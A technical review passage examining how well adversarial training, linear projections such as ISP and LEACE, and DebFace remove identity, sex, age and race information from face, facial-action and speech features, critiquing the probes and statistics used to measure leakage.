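*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows that the adversary's score can be misleading. The encoder was trained on tweets to predict whether the accompanying emoji was positive or negative. The adversary was trained to predict whether the tweet was in African-American or standard American English, a stand-in for the author's race. The data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training,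 accuracy was 59.7%.

A new classifier reached 64.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary and 56.0% when it was trained with one, so the penalty removed some of the information. The adversary itself reached 49.0%, and its size can't explain the gap between 49.0% and 56.0%, since both classifiers had the same design. Information also remained in the tweets the encoder was trained on. New classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the rest beat the adversary by 8 to 14 points across four pairs of tasks and traits. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's score from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the encoder could not learn its main task.

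Adversarial training can leave a person's identity recoverable from facial features. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to predict sex from 74,000 photographs of 500 people, then trained a new classifier to identify the person from the network's features. The new classifier was right 33.7% of the time when the network was trained without an adversary and 30.2% of the time when it was trained with one. Always guessing the most common person would be right 1.4% of the time. The network predicted sex with about 98% accuracy in both cases.

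Song and Shmatikov also built a stronger attack. They trained a separate network to recognise people, then a one-layer network to convert the adversarially trained features into that network's features, and finally a classifier on the converted features. This attack identified the person 40.4% of the time, more often than the plain classifier did on features learned without adversarial training. Their table lists the gain from converting the features as 12.2 points, but the accuracies differ by 10.1. They attribute the lower leakage reported in earlier work to its weak test, a logistic regression simpler than the adversary it was checking.

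Other designs have the same weakness. In one variant of the method that Öztürk and colleagues developed for face recognition features, the training classifier received a noisy sample of the features and predicted sex with at most 51.8% accuracy. A classifier trained afterwards on the features themselves reached at least 62.2%. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), an adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the true attributes during training, but a new logistic regression could still recover much of the signal.

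### How to run a probe

A classifier trained on frozen features to see what they reveal is called a probe. A careful test of identity goes as follows.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the features of every frame.
2. Divide the frames into training and test sets by recording, so that no video supplies frames to both.
3. Train a linear classifier to name the person, after rescaling each feature to the same spread.
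4. Repeat with non-linear classifiers, and keep the highest test accuracy.
5. Compare the result with chance, with the same probe on an encoder trained without the penalty, and with a probe that receives only the AU labels.

The label-only probe shows how well the movements alone identify people.

Öztürk and colleagues use four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a network with four hidden layers, nearest neighbours, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Each can miss what another finds. After one linear projection method, for instance, logistic regression predicted sex no better than chance, while the network was 96% accurate. When the features were bunched around one direction, a deep network trained without rescaled inputs or class weights put every image in the larger class, which could be mistaken for successful removal. The highest of several noisy scores tends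 to be slightly above chance even when no information about the trait is left, so Öztürk and colleagues count any accuracy up to 52.5% as near chance for a two-way trait.

They also prove that a probe gives evidence in only one direction. Let H be the entropy of the identity labels, which is ln 41, or 3.71, for 41 equally common people. If a probe's average cross-entropy loss on new frames is L, then

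information about identity in the features ≥ H − L.

A probe with a loss of 2.50 shows that the features contain at least 1.21 units of information about identity. A loss of 3.71 shows only that they contain at least zero, which was already known. The features may still contain information that a better probe would find.

### The probe on BP4D

Ning and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify people from their AU detector's features. For each of BP4D's 41 people, they drew 100 random frames, using 70 to train the probe and 30 to test it. Chance accuracy was 1/41, or 2.4%.

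| Encoder | After 1 epoch | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | over 50% | up to 83% |
| Identity adversary | 4.6% | 27.9% (epoch 19) |

The adversary clearly made people harder to identify, but 27.9% is more than eleven times chance, and accuracy rose during training. The best detector on the BP4D fold used for tuning came from epoch 21, so the finished model is probably closer to the second figure than the first. The adversary was also a linear head. If its loss was no better than chance, as one reading of the paper's numbers implies, a new linear head recovered identity information that the adversary had missed, as happened with the tweets.

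Ning and colleagues suggest that the probe may identify people from the area outside the face, because each person's training and test frames are so alike. That is plausible. Each person has 160 seconds of labelled video, and if the frames came from it, about half of the test frames were within 0.8 seconds of a training frame. The hair, clothing, lighting and often the pose barely change in that time, so the probe could score well by matching near-duplicates, without using anything that would identify the person in another video.

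Testing the probe on tasks it was not trained on would remove the near-duplicates but probably not the clothing cue. Removing that cue would require recordings from different days. Masking is another option. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a study of identity in general-purpose image encoders, George, Yeh and colleagues blur the face in two pictures of the same person and measure how much the similarity of their features falls, then repeat this with a ring of equal area around the face. They also paste another person's face into a picture and check whether the original is closer to this altered version or to a picture of the same person elsewhere. Networks built for face recognition relied mainly on the face, while the surroundings could influence the general-purpose encoders. Running these tests on an AU detector would show whether the remaining 27.9% comes from the face.

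Whether the features identify a person by face or by shirt matters more for privacy than for AU detection. A shirt won't identify someone a week later, but if each person wears only one shirt in the training set, a model can learn who smiles a lot from the shirt just as well as from the face.

The 27.9% is also an average, and the probe's accuracy may vary greatly from person to person. If the encoder came from one fold of the usual three-fold split, it was trained on about 27 of the 41 people. The average would be the same if the probe were at chance on those 27 and 77% accurate on the other 14, or 41% accurate on the 27 and at chance on the 14. In the first case, the adversary would have hidden the identities of only the people it was trained on. Ning and colleagues do not say which people the encoder was trained on or report separate accuracies for the two groups.

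The 83% also needs a baseline. The encoder had been pretrained on nine million faces, and the probe was already right more than half the time after one epoch of AU training. Without a probe of the encoder before that epoch, it is unclear whether AU training taught the model to identify people or the model could already do so.

### A measure to replace accuracy

Li and Abd-Almageed (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, object to probe accuracy altogether. Features have thousands of numbers and a trait has only a few values, so they argue that a small classifier can always find some mapping between the two, even a spurious one. They propose dividing the information that the features R hold about a trait Z by the entropy of the trait:

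B = I(R, Z) / H(Z).

B is 0 if the features reveal nothing about the trait and 1 if they determine it. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the estimated information about sex was 0.636 and the entropy was 0.667, so B, the ratio of the two, was 0.95.

To estimate the information, they train a network T to score pairs of features and trait values. It learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs made by shuffling. The estimate is

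I ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

In one test, the labels were deliberately paired with features from a different batch of images. The probe's accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the correct features, while B fell from 0.874 to almost zero.

This warning is fair, but probes are still useful. If features and labels are unrelated, no classifier can do better on unseen pairs than always guessing the most common label, except by luck. An accuracy of 99.9% therefore suggests that the probe was scored on the pairs it was trained on, or that the pairing was not random. Testing the probe on separate images avoids this problem, and training one on shuffled labels is an easy check. The estimate of B also comes from a trained network, so a weak network will underestimate the information, just as a weak probe does.

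Accuracy and B are related through Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that gives the least information a given accuracy requires. For 41 equally common people, 83% accuracy requires at least 2.63 nats, or 71% of the entropy, and 27.9% accuracy requires at least 0.46 nats, or 12%. On the probe's frames, B would therefore be at least 0.71 for one of Ning and colleagues' encoders and at least 0.12 for the other. Li and Abd-Almageed themselves tested only sex and race.

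### People the adversary never trained on

A probe that names people is a closed-set test. It chooses from a fixed list and needs training frames of everyone on the list. An open-set test checks whether the features can be used to tell if two pictures show the same person, for people who appeared in neither the encoder's training data nor the probe's. A closed-set result can't replace an open-set one, because training against an adversary with 27 outputs doesn't directly constrain how the encoder represents anyone else.

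Suppose a face has only two permanent measurements, width u and eye spacing v. The encoder outputs one feature for the mouth and another equal to u − v.

| Person | In training? | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | no | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| E | no | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The second feature is 0 for everyone in training, so no adversary, however large, can use it to distinguish A, B and C, and the penalty on it is zero for any λ. But it separates D from E perfectly.

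Describing a face with more numbers gives an encoder more room to hide its training subjects while still distinguishing strangers. The average features of 27 training subjects differ along at most 26 directions. If 512 numbers describe a face, a linear encoder could discard all 26 directions and keep 486 others that might distinguish strangers. Strangers also differ along some of the discarded directions, so hiding the training subjects may partly hide other people. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

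The clearest experiment comes from speech. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, trained a speech recogniser against an adversary that tried to identify which of 251 speakers was talking. They then froze the encoder and trained the adversary for five more epochs so that it could catch up. The open-set test used 29 other speakers, with 997 same-speaker comparisons and 20,653 different-speaker ones. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means that speakers are easier to recognise.

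| Features | Naming the 251 speakers (accuracy) | Comparing new speakers (equal error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio features | 93.1% | 5.7% |
| Recogniser, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% |
| Adversary, weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| Adversary, weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% |

The adversary nearly eliminated closed-set recognition, but new speakers became slightly easier to recognise. Most of the protection for new speakers came from ordinary speech-recognition training, which discards much of the voice even without an adversary. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too few speakers or too little capacity, or that naming speakers is a different task from comparing them. The experiment covers one collection of recordings, and faces may behave differently, but it shows that features can have a very low closed-set score and still give no protection to people outside the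 training set. *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.01% identity leakage, which is also a closed-set figure.

### Counting pairs

Open-set verification computes a similarity score for two pictures, usually the cosine of the angle between their features, and accepts them as the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. *IDFace* (2025), a paper on protecting stored face features, gives the usual definitions, in which the true accept rate (TAR) is the share of same-person pairs accepted and the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs accepted.

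George and colleagues' test sets each have 80 people with 20 pictures per person. Each person has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 same-person pairs, for a total of 15,200. The 1,600 pictures form 1,279,200 pairs, so 1,264,000 pairs show different people. At a FAR of 1 in 1,000, the threshold accepts 1,264 of the different-person pairs. If it also accepts 3,040 of the same-person pairs, the TAR is 20%.

If the features contained no information about identity, same-person pairs would pass as often as different-person pairs, so the TAR would equal the FAR. At a FAR of 0.1%, a TAR of 20% is 200 times the chance rate, so features with a TAR that looks small may still contain a good deal of information about identity.

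Measuring a low false accept rate (FAR) requires many different-person pairs. George and colleagues report the true accept rate (TAR) at a FAR of 1 in 10,000, but on one dataset they sampled only about 6,400 such pairs. A single false match among these gives a FAR of about 1.6 in 10,000, which is above the target. Their TARs for that dataset are therefore approximate, including 19.8% for the general-purpose encoder CLIP and 94.0% for the face recognition network ArcFace. Their protocol is otherwise careful. They use separate groups of people to train the comparison, set the threshold and run the test.

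AU datasets are far too small for such rates. A BP4D test fold of 14 people, with one frame from each of the eight tasks, gives 392 same-person pairs and 5,824 different-person pairs, but the different-person pairs come from only 91 pairs of people. Two people who look alike could produce 64 false matches, or 1.1% of the different-person pairs, so a result at a FAR below 1% could depend on a single resemblance. It would be better to run the AU encoder on a large face recognition dataset. This needs no AU labels, and using pictures taken on different days would also avoid the problem of people wearing the same clothes in every frame.

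### Present or used

A successful identity probe does not show that the AU head uses identity information, since the head can ignore it. Suppose the features are m for the mouth and d for the person, with d = −2 for person A and d = 2 for person B, and the head computes the smile score 3m + c × d. A probe can use d to tell A from B perfectly, whatever c is. If c = 0, the head ignores d. If c = 0.5, B's score is 2 higher than A's for the same mouth, so if A's smile probability is 50%, B's is 88%.

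Several tests can detect this kind of use.

- **Shift the features.** Take person A's features and add the difference between B's and A's averages, computed only over frames with the same AU labels. If the predicted probabilities change, the head is responding to something about the person.
- **Probe the scores.** Train a probe on the twelve AU scores in place of the features. If it identifies people better than a probe on the twelve true labels does, the scores carry extra information about the person. Some of that may be legitimate, such as how broadly someone smiles.
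- **Compare false alarms.** In recordings held out of training, check whether training subjects who smile often also get more false alarms when they aren't smiling. A detector that uses the person's smile rate would show this, although frequent smilers may also have more faint smiles that the coders left unlabelled.
- **Swap the face.** Replace the face in a frame with another person's while keeping the expression, then compare the AU scores. This needs a human coder to confirm that the expression really stayed the same.

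The feature shift is the most direct of these and needs no new data, but it can produce combinations of features that no real face would. A large change in the scores is then partly due to unfamiliar input, so it is useful to compare it with the change from a shift of the same size in a random direction.

Li and Abd-Almageed criticise fairness measures that examine only a model's predictions, because predictions can look fair while the features still encode the trait. This matters more when the features are shared than when only the predictions are. Ning and colleagues' adversary lowered the probe's accuracy and raised F1, but they do not report testing whether the AU head had been using the removed identity information.

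## Projecting identity out of a finished model

Adversaries and batch penalties act while the encoder trains. Someone who has only the finished encoder can still remove identity from its features with one fixed matrix if they have some pictures labelled by person. They average each person's features, find the directions along which these averages differ, and use the matrix to delete those directions from every picture's features. They must then retrain the AU head on the remaining features, which is quick because the encoder stays frozen.

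Deleting a direction from the features has the same effect on a linear head's output as removing that direction from the head's weights. If w holds the weights and P is the matrix that deletes the direction, then w · (Pz) = (Pw) · z for any features z. In the example where the head computed 3m + c × d from the mouth m and the person d, deleting d is the same as setting c to zero.

### Finding the directions

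George and colleagues call their version the Identity Sanitization Projection (ISP). It has five steps.

1. Average the features of each person i over their n pictures, μ_i = (1/n) Σ_j z_ij, then average these over the m people to get μ.
2. Place the centred means μ_i − μ side by side as the columns of a matrix M.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how widely the people's averages spread along them.
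4. Keep the first r columns, U_r, and form P = I − U_r U_rᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.
5. Replace the features z of every picture with Pz, rescaled to length 1.

Averaging cancels much of what changes between a person's pictures, such as pose and expression. Whatever stays the same, such as a shirt worn throughout one recording session, remains in the average along with the face. The centred means add up to zero, so m people give at most m − 1 directions (26 for 27 training subjects).

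Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers, two for the shape of the face and one for the mouth, and everyone smiles equally often. Three people, A, B and C, have average features (3, 4, 1), (−3, −4, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The centred means are (3, 4, 0), (−3, −4, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which lie on one line, so U has a single useful column, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The rows of P are (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Before rescaling, P maps a frame of A with the features (3, 4, 2) to (0, 0, 2), removing the face shape and keeping the mouth value.

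The average of a new person D, (1.5, 2, 1), becomes (0, 0, 1), just like those of A, B and C. But the average of another new person E, (−4, 3, 1), doesn't change, because E differs from the others along a direction in which A, B and C were all the same.

### What the guarantees cover

When r is large enough to remove every direction in M, all the people used to fit the projection have the same average features. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from language model features, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when these averages are equal. The same condition makes the cross-covariance penalty zero.

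Several projections can equalise the averages, and the LEACE method is the one that changes the features least in mean square. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Π picks out the directions in which the rescaled features vary with the person, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an older method, iterative nullspace projection, which trains classifiers instead of comparing averages. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted trait and deletes the directions it uses, until no new classifier beats guessing. In a test on word vectors with gender as the trait, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the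 Bush* (2022) reported comparable protection from a single projection along the difference between the two class averages, with less disturbance to the remaining features. With 27 people instead of two genders, each round of the iterative method can delete up to 27 directions, so many rounds would discard a large part of the features.

The guarantees apply only to linear probes on the data used to fit the projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both limits on celebrity photographs from CelebA, using LEACE to erase labelled facial attributes from the features of four general-purpose encoders. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. On people outside the fitting data, the linear probe reached 0.538 to 0.554, and a small non-linear network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Öztürk and colleagues also used LEACE, and in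 their tests sex remained 96% predictable to a network, no less than without the projection.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a projection intended to defeat non-linear probes as well as linear ones, by matching the whole distribution of features across classes. For identity, each class is one person, so the method would have to estimate each person's distribution from a few seconds or minutes of video.

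Identity also has more values than these methods usually handle. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which applies LEACE to subject labels in brain recordings, points out that the method becomes undefined when the number of people minus one reaches the number of features. On a face dataset with thousands of people, it would leave nothing of a 512-number feature vector. ISP avoids this by deleting only the r strongest directions, but then the average features of even the people it was fitted on generally still differ a little, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

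### When people smile at different rates

If people differ in how often they smile, their average features differ partly because of the smiles, so the projection removes some of the smile along with identity. Suppose there are two features, face and mouth. Person A's face value is 2 and person B's is 0, and a smile raises the mouth value from 0 to 1. A smiles in 80% of frames and B in 20%, so their averages are (2, 0.8) and (0, 0.2). The difference, (2, 0.6), points partly along the mouth feature, and deleting that direction leaves one coordinate.

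| Person | Neutral frame | Smiling frame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.57 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The averages are equal, so no linear classifier can tell A from B better than chance. But A's smile is now only 0.38 above B's neutral face, although a smile adds 0.96, and with realistic noise a detector will confuse the two. A and B also remain easy to tell apart within the smiling frames. He and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no trait is associated with the label, features with equal averages across the trait must either lose the linear signal for the label or still reveal the trait among examples with the same label.

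They fix this by equalising the averages within each label. In the example, A's and B's smiling frames differ by (2, 0), and so do their neutral frames. Deleting that direction removes the face and leaves the mouth unchanged. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the trait was the presence of a chest tube. A linear detector's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after ordinary LEACE, but only to 0.865 with the version that works within labels. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement, training each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen label.

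For AUs, each linear head could have its own projection, fitted to frames with and without the movement that head detects. With 27 people, this would delete at most 52 directions per head, and the smile head's projection could safely remove a direction that the brow head needs.

### The Identity Sanitization Projection on four encoders

George and colleagues tested ISP on four encoders that were not trained to recognise faces. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, and SSCD detects copied images. They used two face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2, and took 320 people from each to fit the projection, 80 for validation and 80 for testing. They removed 256 directions from the features of DINOv2 and 192 from those of each of the other three.

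The attacker is a linear probe that learns how to compare two pictures. It trains on 1, 4 or 16 labelled pictures of each of the 320 training people. The figures below are the percentages of same-person pairs it accepts among the 80 test people, with a target false accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Test data | Encoder | 1 picture: no projection | Fitted on same dataset | Fitted on other dataset | 16 pictures: no projection | Fitted on same dataset | Fitted on other dataset |
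|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DINOv2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| CelebA | SSCD | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| VGGFace2 | DINOv2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| VGGFace2 | DINOv3 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| VGGFace2 | CLIP | 3.5 | 0.1 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
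| VGGFace2 | SSCD | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Counting the runs with four pictures, a projection fitted on the same dataset lowered the rate in all 24 comparisons, and one fitted on the other dataset lowered it in 21 of 24. The projection therefore probably removes information that identifies new people.

George and colleagues go further and describe the result as near chance, but the table does not support this. Chance at this setting is 0.01%. CLIP on CelebA falls only from 16.4% to 11.9% with one picture, which is still more than a thousand times chance, and the 3.5% for DINOv2 is 350 times chance. They suggest choosing the number of directions to reach 5% or less, but CLIP misses that target on CelebA in every setting.

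The results are also very noisy. With one training picture per person, the projection fitted on CelebA raised the attack's success rate on CLIP's VGGFace2 features from 3.5% to 13.0%, but with 16 pictures it lowered the rate from 14.1% to 4.6%. The attack on unprojected DINOv3 features did better with one picture per person (9.6%) than with 16 (5.6%), although more data should help an attacker. For unprojected CLIP features on CelebA with 16 pictures, the rate was 19.8% in the main test but 7.3% in a separate test of how many directions to delete. The main test used five random seeds and the separate test used three, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

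This is probably partly because CelebA has only about 6,400 different-person pairs, too few to measure the target rate. A presentation published by NIST (2015), the US standards institute, gives the "rule of 3": if an event never happens in N independent trials, its true rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Even with zero false matches in 6,400 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 4.7 in 10,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent pairs with no false matches. A slightly different threshold could therefore account for swings like CLIP's.

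There may also be few same-person pairs. The described procedure sets aside the pictures given to the probe. At 16 per person, that leaves each test person with four pictures, which form six pairs. The total is then 480 pairs, but the paper lists 15,200.

The study also lacks a control for deleting so many directions. Going by the encoder sizes listed for another of its experiments, ISP removes half of DINOv3's 384 features, a third of DINOv2's 768 and three eighths of the 512 in CLIP and SSCD. That might make any two pictures harder to match, whatever the directions represent. Öztürk and colleagues found that keeping fewer dimensions, without using labels, beat several methods designed to remove sex over much of the range they tested. A control for ISP would fit the projection after shuffling the identity labels on the pictures.

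All four researchers work at Persona Identities, an identity-verification company. They argue that businesses barred from using face recognition need encoders that do not identify people, so a finding that these encoders reveal little has commercial value.

### A non-linear probe that was too weak

George and colleagues repeated the test with a network of two hidden layers. For CLIP on CelebA with 16 pictures, the network's rate fell from 26.9% to 0.5% after the projection. They suggest that ISP may also remove information that moderate non-linear attackers could use, but stress that this is not guaranteed.

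The linear probe, however, still accepted 13.0% of same-person pairs from the same projected features. A network with hidden layers can closely imitate a linear probe, so its 0.5% points to poor training or a badly placed threshold. The network also did worse than the linear probe on unprojected VGGFace2 features from CLIP, again with 16 pictures, reaching 2.3% compared with 14.1%. Leakage after projection is therefore at least 13.0%, the rate of the strongest attacker.

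They also ran four published attacks that try to rebuild a face from its features, and used face recognition networks to check whether the rebuilt face matched the original. The attacks succeeded 67% to 100% of the time on ArcFace and at most 9% of the time on the four general encoders. Projection made no consistent difference to these rates, so the attacks show little about what it removes.

### The cost to other tasks

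To measure what the projection removes besides identity, George and colleagues applied the version fitted on VGGFace2 to ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday objects. Each figure is the projected encoder's accuracy as a percentage of the unprojected encoder's.

| Encoder | Nearest-neighbour classifier | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 100.1 | 99.2 |
| DINOv3 | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| CLIP | 98.3 | 100.7 |
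| SSCD | 85.4 | 83.3 |

SSCD, which is not designed to classify objects, kept 95% of its accuracy at ranking the correct copied image first. LEACE reduced performance about as much as ISP on nearly every measure.

Dogs and aeroplanes are an easy test for a projection fitted on faces. Facial movements are much closer to identity, but the study includes no expression or AU task. If a smile moves the features at an angle θ to the deleted subspace, the projection keeps a fraction sin θ of that movement, which is half at 30 degrees. *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models* (2021) analyses this angle for models of face shape, in which a given shape can come partly from a person's anatomy and partly from an expression.

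Some older evidence suggests that a linear separation can help. *Improving Facial Analysis and Performance Driven Animation through Disentangling Identity and Expression* (2015) used 100 numbers for identity and 30 for expression to describe landmark positions and aligned images from 123 people. Normalising identity improved AU detection on average. The participants posed single expressions on request, starting from a neutral face, which makes identity and expression easier to separate than in spontaneous video.

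### Why a projection might work on strangers

A projection fitted on some people can hide others if everyone differs along the same few directions. Prince and Elder (2007), in *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis for Inferences About Identity*, modelled faces as a sum of variation between people and variation within one person. Such a model can be written as

x = μ + Fh + Gw + noise,

where h describes the person and stays the same in all their pictures, and w describes the conditions of one picture. If F has q columns, the averages of q + 1 sufficiently varied people span every direction that identity can take. Deleting those directions then removes Fh for everybody, including people absent from the fitting data.

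Whether q is small is unknown for most encoders. Öztürk and colleagues cite an estimate that one face recognition network's features have about 16 independent dimensions. But reducing the features to 16 numbers lowered the share of same-person pairs accepted from 71.3% to 59.8%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The features may also lie on a curved surface, which a linear projection would need more than 16 directions to cover.

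George and colleagues argue that the identity directions are universal, because those fitted on CelebA and on VGGFace2 nearly coincide. The cosine of the smallest angle between the two sets is at least 0.9977 for all four encoders. However, two large subspaces almost always contain a close pair of directions, even when they are unrelated. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives how such angles are distributed for random subspaces. If each subspace fills a fraction a of the space, up to a half, the largest cosine is about 2√(a(1 − a)). For random subspaces of the sizes ISP deletes, that gives 1.00 for DINOv3, 0.97 for CLIP and SSCD, and 0.94 for DINOv2. A useful comparison would list all 192 or 256 cosines next to those for random subspaces. The accept rates after cross-dataset projection are better evidence of a shared subspace, although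 they are noisy.

Adding people to the fitting data did not reliably help either. With 192 directions deleted, DINOv3's rate on CelebA was 1.5% when the averages came from 320 people and 5.4% when they came from 640, compared with 6.2% without projection. CLIP's rate rose from 3.5% to 6.7% over the same increase, then fell to 1.5% with 2,000 people.

An AU dataset has far fewer people than any of these. The 26 directions from 27 subjects can't cover an identity subspace with 100 dimensions, and an encoder trained on the same 27 people may represent them differently from people it hasn't seen. To remove the identity of unseen people, one could instead fit the projection on a large face recognition dataset, which also suits open-set tests. But its celebrity photographs may differ from laboratory video in pose, lighting and resolution, so the directions that separate celebrities may miss some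 that separate people filmed there.

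## Removing age, sex and skin tone

In face recognition, the features have to identify the person, and the information to remove is a trait such as sex. Organisations that use face recognition usually store each person's features, known as a template, instead of a photograph. Anyone who steals the templates can train a classifier to infer traits from them. Öztürk and colleagues used features from the ArcFace recognition network to predict sex with 96% balanced accuracy and race (in four groups) with 90%, although the network was not trained to predict either.

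BR-Net and the conditional skin-type penalty hid skin type from networks that predicted sex, a task that doesn't require skin type. Recognising people is different, because sex and ancestry help to tell them apart.

### Why identity reveals sex

If features reveal exactly who someone is, they also reveal that person's sex, because each person has one recorded sex. An attacker who has a labelled picture of the same person can find it by matching the features of the two pictures. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that removal can protect only people the attacker has no labelled pictures of, and that it must reduce recognition accuracy.

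In principle, removing sex from facial features could remove very little information about identity. Suppose an encoder paired each man in a population of a million with a different woman and gave both the same features. The features would reveal nothing about sex, and the system would confuse each person with only one other. A real encoder can't do this because it has to handle people it has never seen, using general measurements such as jaw width. These vary between the sexes and also among people of the same sex, so discarding them removes information about both sex and identity.

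Information about sex also helps a system reject strangers. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 0.20% of same-sex pairs of strangers and 0.02% of opposite-sex pairs. If half the pairs are same-sex, the false accept rate (FAR) is 0.11%. If the features lose all information about sex, opposite-sex pairs become as easy to confuse as same-sex ones, and the FAR rises to 0.20%. A stricter threshold would lower the FAR again but also reject more genuine matches.

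Age is easier to remove because one person can be photographed at many ages, so identity does not determine it. The method that decorrelated identity and age features even improved matching slightly.

### DebFace: four sets of features

*Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2019) introduced DebFace, whose encoder turns a face into four lists of 512 numbers, one each for identity, sex, age and race. DebFace's loss has three parts.

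1. **Classification.** Four classifiers each read their own list and predict their own label. The encoder trains with them.
2. **Adversarial loss.** Each classifier also reads lists meant for other labels. For example, the sex classifier reads the identity list. The encoder trains to make the resulting predictions uniform, by lowering −(1/K) Σ ln q_k, where q_k is the probability given to class k out of K.
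3. **Factorisation loss.** A fifth classifier reads all four lists together and learns to tell real combinations from artificial ones, made by shuffling each list among the images in a batch. The encoder trains to make this classifier guess.

For two classes, the loss in part 2 is 0.69 when the classifier gives each class 50%, and 2.31 when it gives one of them 99%. Its optimum is a uniform guess, as with the maximum-entropy objective, but its gradient stays large when the classifier is almost certain. At 99%, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores has size 0.49, compared with 0.05 for maximum entropy.

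The sex classifier in the second part learns only from the sex list, so it may not detect sex information that the encoder stores in a different form in the identity list. The third part can catch this, because a male identity list appears next to a female sex list only in shuffled combinations.

Gong and colleagues trained DebFace on a large collection of celebrity photographs. The photographs had no demographic labels, so they used three other networks to estimate them. To measure how much demographic information remained in the identity list, they trained a small network to predict each trait from it.

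| Trait | Ordinary recogniser | DebFace identity list | Chance if groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 95.3% | 73.4% | 50% |
| Race (four groups) | 89.8% | 61.8% | 25% |
| Age (six groups) | 78.1% | 49.9% | 17% |

All three traits became much harder to predict, but accuracy stayed well above chance for each. The paper does not report whether the classifiers were trained and tested on different people. If some people were in both sets, the classifiers could have predicted their traits by matching them to their training examples.

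The effect on accuracy depends on the test. On LFW, a standard set of face pairs, accuracy fell from 99.38% to 98.97%, or two thirds more errors. On the harder IJB-C benchmark, the true accept rate (TAR) fell from 92.9% to 89.5% at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, but rose from 80.2% to 82.0% at 1 in 100,000. A small additional network that recombined the identity, sex and race lists restored the accuracy on LFW and matched or beat the ordinary recogniser on IJB-C. Pairs from different demographic groups made up a larger share of DebFace's false accepts than of the ordinary recogniser's, as one would expect if sex and race had helped the ordinary recogniser tell people apart.

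Gong and colleagues combined four datasets and divided the faces into 48 groups by sex, race and age. For each group, they computed the AUROC, which here is the chance that a same-person pair scores above a different-person pair. The standard deviation across groups fell from 6.83 to 5.07 points, and across race groups from 5.49 to 3.70. The gap narrowed partly because groups with many images did worse. Gong and colleagues removed people who appeared in more than one test dataset, but do not mention checking for people who were also in the training set. The training and test data both contain many celebrities, so some people may appear in both.

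They also trained a version to remove only race and compared it with an earlier method that adjusts the training loss for each race.

| Method | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Reported spread | Spread recalculated from these accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 96.27 | 94.68 | 94.82 | 95.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| DebFace | 95.95 | 93.67 | 94.33 | 94.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

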